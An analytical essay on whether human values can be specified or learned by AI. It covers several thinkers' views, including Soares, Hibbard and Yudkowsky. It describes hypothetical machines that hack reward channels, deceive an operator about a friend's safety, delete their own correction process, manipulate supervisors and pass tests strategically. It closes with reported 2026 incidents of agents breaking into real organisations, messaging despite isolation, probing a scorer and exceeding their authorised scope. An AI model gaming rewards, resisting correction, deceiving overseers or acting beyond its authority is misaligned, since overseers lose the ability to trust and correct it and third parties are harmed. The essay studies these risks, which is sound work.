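Short formulas for good behaviour can fail in stranger ways. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an agent would become curious and creative if it sought out data in which it could discover new regularities. Soares describes how the agent could reach this goal more easily by building devices that produce encrypted data, which looks random, recording a great deal of it, and then revealing the key. The agent would then find many regularities in the data without learning anything worth knowing.

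In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training a program to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, then building a machine that would cause as much recognised happiness as possible. Soares expects such a machine to mass-produce mechanical dolls that look happy. Nearly everything that has ever looked like a happy human was about two metres tall and mattered morally, so the training examples don't show that size or moral worth is important. Making the dolls small would let the machine produce more recognised happiness, since the material in one 70-kilogram person would make 70,000 one-gram dolls. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

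If the designers add a rule that the smiles must come from real people, the machine might drug people to make them smile. If the designers also forbid drugs, it might stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains directly. Each rule blocks one route, but the machine still seeks the highest count. Soares cites an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that oscillates. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby machines, a solution nobody had thought to rule out.

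These examples show that simple goals can go badly wrong, but the claim that nobody could write an adequate goal is stronger. Soares bases it on Yudkowsky's thesis that value is fragile, so that getting one dimension wrong could destroy nearly all the value of an outcome. In the 2013 conversation, Muehlhauser gave the example of a future that is right in every way except consciousness, and he thought such a future would be worth nothing. Soares assumes the thesis and says that arguing for it is beyond the scope of his paper. The theorem about omitted features gives the thesis some support, but only for a machine that optimises without limit and for features that can get bad enough.

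OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Both describe in ordinary language much of what the company wants, but neither is a utility function. Each relies on a model that has already learned what words such as "honest" and "harmful" mean, and on training that makes the model act accordingly. Written instructions can guide such a model far better than they could guide the machines Soares had in mind, because the model has learned to understand English.

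*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. If people have no single utility function, writing more carefully won't solve this problem.

### Hibbard's case that machines will learn values

Hibbard agreed that any written summary of human values would be inaccurate, but he thought this was a reason for optimism about learning. In an exchange of letters with Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the organisation that later became MIRI, he compared values to language (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012, *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*). Linguists had spent generations writing rules, but programs based on those rules worked poorly, and programs that learned from large amounts of real text did better. People also learn what their friends and relatives value by spending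 time with them. Hibbard concluded that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn human values.

Muehlhauser accepted this but replied that "capability does not imply motivation". A great many goals would lead a superintelligent machine to wipe out humanity, and he thought making the first such machine care about human values would be like making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant. Soares makes a similar point with evolution. People understand that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but they don't conclude that contraception is wrong.

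Muehlhauser also doubted that "learn human values and maximise their satisfaction" was clear enough to program. The instruction leaves open whether an uploaded mind counts as human, whether "values" means people's present drives or what they would want after reflection, and how to combine the wishes of different people.

Hibbard answered that a machine could avoid the worst outcome without settling these questions. He argued that every reasonable person ranks human extinction at the bottom, so a utility function built from people's values should too, for a range of ways of combining those values. Muehlhauser objected that most people think some fates are worse than death, and that some philosophers, such as David Benatar, think it would be better if nobody existed. Hibbard changed his description of extinction from "maximally negative" to "nearly maximal" and kept his conclusion. Muehlhauser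 pointed out that humanity could also survive in terrible futures, for instance in zoos.

Hibbard's argument is a good reply to the claim that a machine needs a perfect account of human values to leave people alive. A rough account would be enough, as long as extinction ranks low on every version of it. But the argument covers only a machine that already acts on what it has learned about people, and Muehlhauser doubted that a machine would do so. Hibbard worried more about a machine that understood the values of its rich and powerful owners perfectly and helped them dominate everyone else.

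### What language models know about values

Language models have since made Hibbard's prediction testable. They learned from text people wrote, and they can answer ordinary moral questions sensibly. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) asked whether people at MIRI should change their minds, given that GPT-4 seemed to follow instructions and stay within moral limits fairly well.

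Barnett claimed that human values are easier to specify than MIRI had suggested, not that MIRI had expected machines to misunderstand them. By specifying values, he meant producing a function that people can use to find out how good an outcome is. A machine that understands values but lies or stays silent doesn't give people such a function, while a model that answers their questions comes much closer. He treated whether a model cares about those values as a separate question.

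Defenders of the original argument replied that getting a machine to understand human goals had never been the hard part. Earlier writings support them. Soares wrote in 2015 that a system smart enough to work out its designers' intentions would not be compelled to act on them, and Muehlhauser had said much the same in 2012.

The record also partly supports Barnett. In 2013, Yudkowsky argued that superintelligent machines would form predictive concepts easily but would have no natural ability to get moral concepts right. He gave the example of whether Terri Schiavo, an American woman in a vegetative state whose family fought in court over her care, counted as a person. A machine that draws this line elsewhere makes no mistake about the physical world, so nothing corrects it. But a language model has to predict what people write, and people wrote a great deal about Schiavo, so a model that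 doesn't learn how they use the word "person" will predict less accurately.

This corrects the model's account of how people talk about moral questions, and designers need that correction if they want to consult the account. But it doesn't make the model act on the account, just as describing a poisoner's conscience doesn't make a novelist share it.

The disagreement also depends on how accurate a specification has to be. If a machine's judgements only need to match those of a sensible person on ordinary questions, language models may already be close. But if designers train a powerful policy to earn high scores from a language model, the scores also have to be right on whatever unusual outcomes the policy finds, because a model that scores 9,999 plans correctly can still give a high score to one worth −100.

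Barnett's point therefore weakens the claim that specifying values is hopelessly difficult, but not the narrower claim that nobody can write values out by hand, because GPT-4's understanding of them came from learning.

### Why a reward signal is no substitute

Designers could skip the specification and reward the machine whenever they like what it does. Soares thinks that a sufficiently intelligent system trained this way would behave as intended "only until it can gain decisive control over its reward channel". If the reward comes from a button, the system could get it more reliably by pressing the button itself than by pleasing the person who presses it.

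Soares gives an example in which the person stays in control of the button. An operator's friend has to go into hiding. The machine can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon him somewhere dangerous and spend the savings on improving the operator's life. In both cases it reports that the friend is safe, and the operator believes it, though he would be horrified to learn that his friend had been abandoned. If the reward is based on what the operator sees, the machine gets more reward for abandoning the friend, because the operator sees the same good news plus some extra comforts.

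Hibbard agreed that goals defined by rewards from the environment cause trouble, and favoured utility functions defined over the machine's model of the world. This would help with the friend, since the model would include where the friend really was, but it wouldn't supply the utility function.

More capable learners can make the problem worse, as with the programmer that exploits gaps in its tests. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, a video-game player good enough to find a scoring glitch stops playing the game properly.

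Soares's warning about the reward channel assumes that a system trained on rewards will end up wanting rewards, which may not be true. *AGI Ruin* argued that many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, and the system might learn any of them. It might then have no interest in the reward button, but its designers wouldn't know what it wanted. That would be a different failure, but the reward signal would still not have served as a utility function.

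Reward signals remain very useful for contest mathematics and other tasks where the score measures nearly everything people want. The argument is about machines with much wider responsibilities.

### Necessary, sufficient or a useful step

If a capable AI pursues outcomes, and people can neither write down the right outcomes nor convey them through rewards, the AI has to learn them from other evidence. This makes value learning necessary for an AI that has a great deal of freedom and optimises hard, though perhaps not for every powerful AI.

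Taylor and colleagues describe two kinds of research. One aims to specify objectives better. The other aims to build machines that do little harm even when their objectives are partly wrong, such as machines that are penalised for large side effects or that stop when a job has gone well enough. A machine like this might search for a treatment for Parkinson's disease using rented computers and never consider filling the world with laboratories. If this approach succeeded, people could get useful work from a machine with a crude objective. Taylor and colleagues admit that the line between the two kinds is blurry, and a designer who penalises side effects has to decide which effects count.

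The ability to learn the right values would not be sufficient, because a machine may have reason to stop the learning. Soares describes a machine that currently values smiling dolls and has a learning process that would correct this. Suppose it rates a world full of dolls at 100 and predicts that further training would lead it to create a different world, which it now rates at 5. If it can delete the learning process, it gets 100 by its present standards instead of 5. It has no reason to value its own correction unless its designers give it one, and Soares knew of no complete proposal for doing so.

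In another of his examples, a machine has perfectly learned its programmers' goal of making diamond, which they define as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Later the machine discovers that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and its new model of the world has no item labelled "carbon atom". It may then be indifferent between all the outcomes it considers likely, so its behaviour would depend on the tiny chance that the old physics was right. To keep its goal, the machine has to recognise that by carbon its programmers meant atoms with six protons in the nucleus. Concepts such as "person" and "harm" could be much harder to carry over to a new model.

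A machine that knows it is missing information might also ask the wrong questions. Soares imagines one that spends its first week asking whether its owners care about wind patterns and its second week asking about hills. By the time it asks whether happy people need to have brains, the programmers have stopped paying attention.

Soares calls value learning "but one component" of a safe system, but he singles it out because other precautions can only prevent disaster, while value learning could let the machine do something good. This makes it a useful step even for someone who doubts that it is strictly necessary. It is also useful in systems far less capable than a superintelligence, since the garden robot would work better if it knew c.

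### Whether ordinary AI work will solve it

In 2013, Steinhardt accepted that finding a rule for inferring utility functions was a real problem. But he thought companies would have plenty of incentive to solve it before anyone built a superhuman AI, because customers would want machines to pursue goals that are hard to specify by hand. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, Yudkowsky replied, "Great! Who's working on it?" Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky said he believed this would still be true in 30 years.

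Steinhardt then remembered some relevant work in which an expert drives a vehicle and a program infers the goals that would explain the driving. It might learn that smooth road with good grip is best, bumpy or slippery road is worse, and leaving the road is very bad. Yudkowsky asked whether the program already had the types of road labelled, and said he would be very impressed if it had formed the concept of slipperiness by itself. The program had not done so. Steinhardt said the work was nowhere near a general solution, but that most programs for learning facts were about as simplistic.

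Yudkowsky proposed a harder test, in which an AI with no knowledge of video games would watch someone play *Super Mario Bros.* and work out that the player wanted to survive or get a high score. It would have to form the concept of survival, then recognize that jumping on one creature and dodging another both serve it. He expected commercial systems to stay well below this level of abstraction until a sudden jump to superintelligence. Today's language models can readily identify what a Mario player is trying to do. They don't meet his condition, because they were trained on text about video games, but commercial development has produced systems that handle human levels of abstraction.

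His forecast that nobody would be working on the problem soon proved wrong. Within four years, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had published on assistance games and inverse reward design, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues, including Amodei, had trained simulated robots on human comparisons. Companies later used the same approach to make chatbots helpful, much as Steinhardt's argument about incentives would suggest.

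This is weaker evidence for Steinhardt than it looks. Christiano was already doing research with MIRI in 2013, and several of the others were openly worried about advanced AI. People who had heard the argument for friendly AI helped start the work, and companies expanded it when it turned out to be profitable, so it doesn't show what the industry would have done unprompted.

Yudkowsky also had a reply that doesn't depend on the forecast. He guessed in conversation that the rule for inferring utilities is only 10% of the work. If so, companies could solve the part that helps them sell products and leave most of the problem unsolved. Nobody has a good way to check the 10% figure.

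Karnofsky accepted that the problem might be extremely hard, and saw this as a reason to wait. He thought better AI would give researchers better tools, and he wanted to study the problem in a laboratory "where you're able to poke your AI" rather than through pure theory. He also expected governments to take the danger seriously once they could see it.

Yudkowsky replied that the plan was like designing a theorem-prover without knowing how an ideal one would work even with unlimited computing power. He agreed with Steinhardt's suggestion that he wanted a concrete proposal for how human supervision would change the AI's values. He also said that a powerful AI would manipulate its supervisors. For example, if people asked one to design a facility that makes proteins to cure malaria, the design might include a small AI labeled "malaria curing efficiency modulator", with an explanation too long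 for anyone to follow. Amodei thought that a good tool for displaying the machine's predictions would catch this, because the future with the small AI in it would look very different. Yudkowsky agreed that friendly AI would be easier than he expected if machines turned out to be easy to understand from the inside.

Soares adds that a test is likely to omit whatever the training omitted, since the same people design both. A machine that knows it is being observed may also pass every test because it won't be released otherwise. Karnofsky's plan works best for machines that are capable enough to be worth studying but not capable enough to pass tests strategically.

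### Models that exceeded their authority in 2026

Researchers now have such a laboratory, and some of the results are alarming. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August 2026 that the agents had exchanged messages although they were supposed to be isolated. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

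This fits the warning about reward signals fairly well. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skill, and the agents targeted the scorer used to measure it. However, METR concluded that the agents wanted to understand the scorer. They had not taken control of it in the way Soares described.

Other cases are harder to interpret. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported in *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into three real organisations. Anthropic had set up the tests incorrectly, so a model might have misjudged where its limits were rather than ignored them.

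A simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute gives cleaner evidence. The Next Web described it in September 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. With OpenAI's protective filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in some runs. It did this more often than the older, less capable GPT-5.6 Sol, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

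The same month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

We can learn little from these failures about whether human values are too complex to write down. "Stay within your authorised scope" is a short instruction, designers can often list exactly which computers a model may touch, and a language model can explain what the instruction means. The failures are better evidence for Muehlhauser's reply to Hibbard, that a machine can have the relevant knowledge without acting on it. Even so, a model might break the rule because it has a different goal, because it was careless, or because its training rewarded finishing the task, and we can't tell which from the reports.

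OpenAI's decision also bears on the dispute about incentives. Steinhardt could say that a company with strong commercial reasons to release a model held it back because it didn't behave as intended, which is the kind of pressure he expected to produce solutions. Yudkowsky could answer that OpenAI had built the model before it knew how to keep it within bounds. But he also said in 2013 that he would be much more optimistic if AI caused a series of disasters of gradually increasing size, so that people could plot them on a chart and prepare, though he didn't expect this to happen. The incidents of 2026 look more like the start of such a series than the sudden jump he feared, although a few early incidents can't rule out a jump later.
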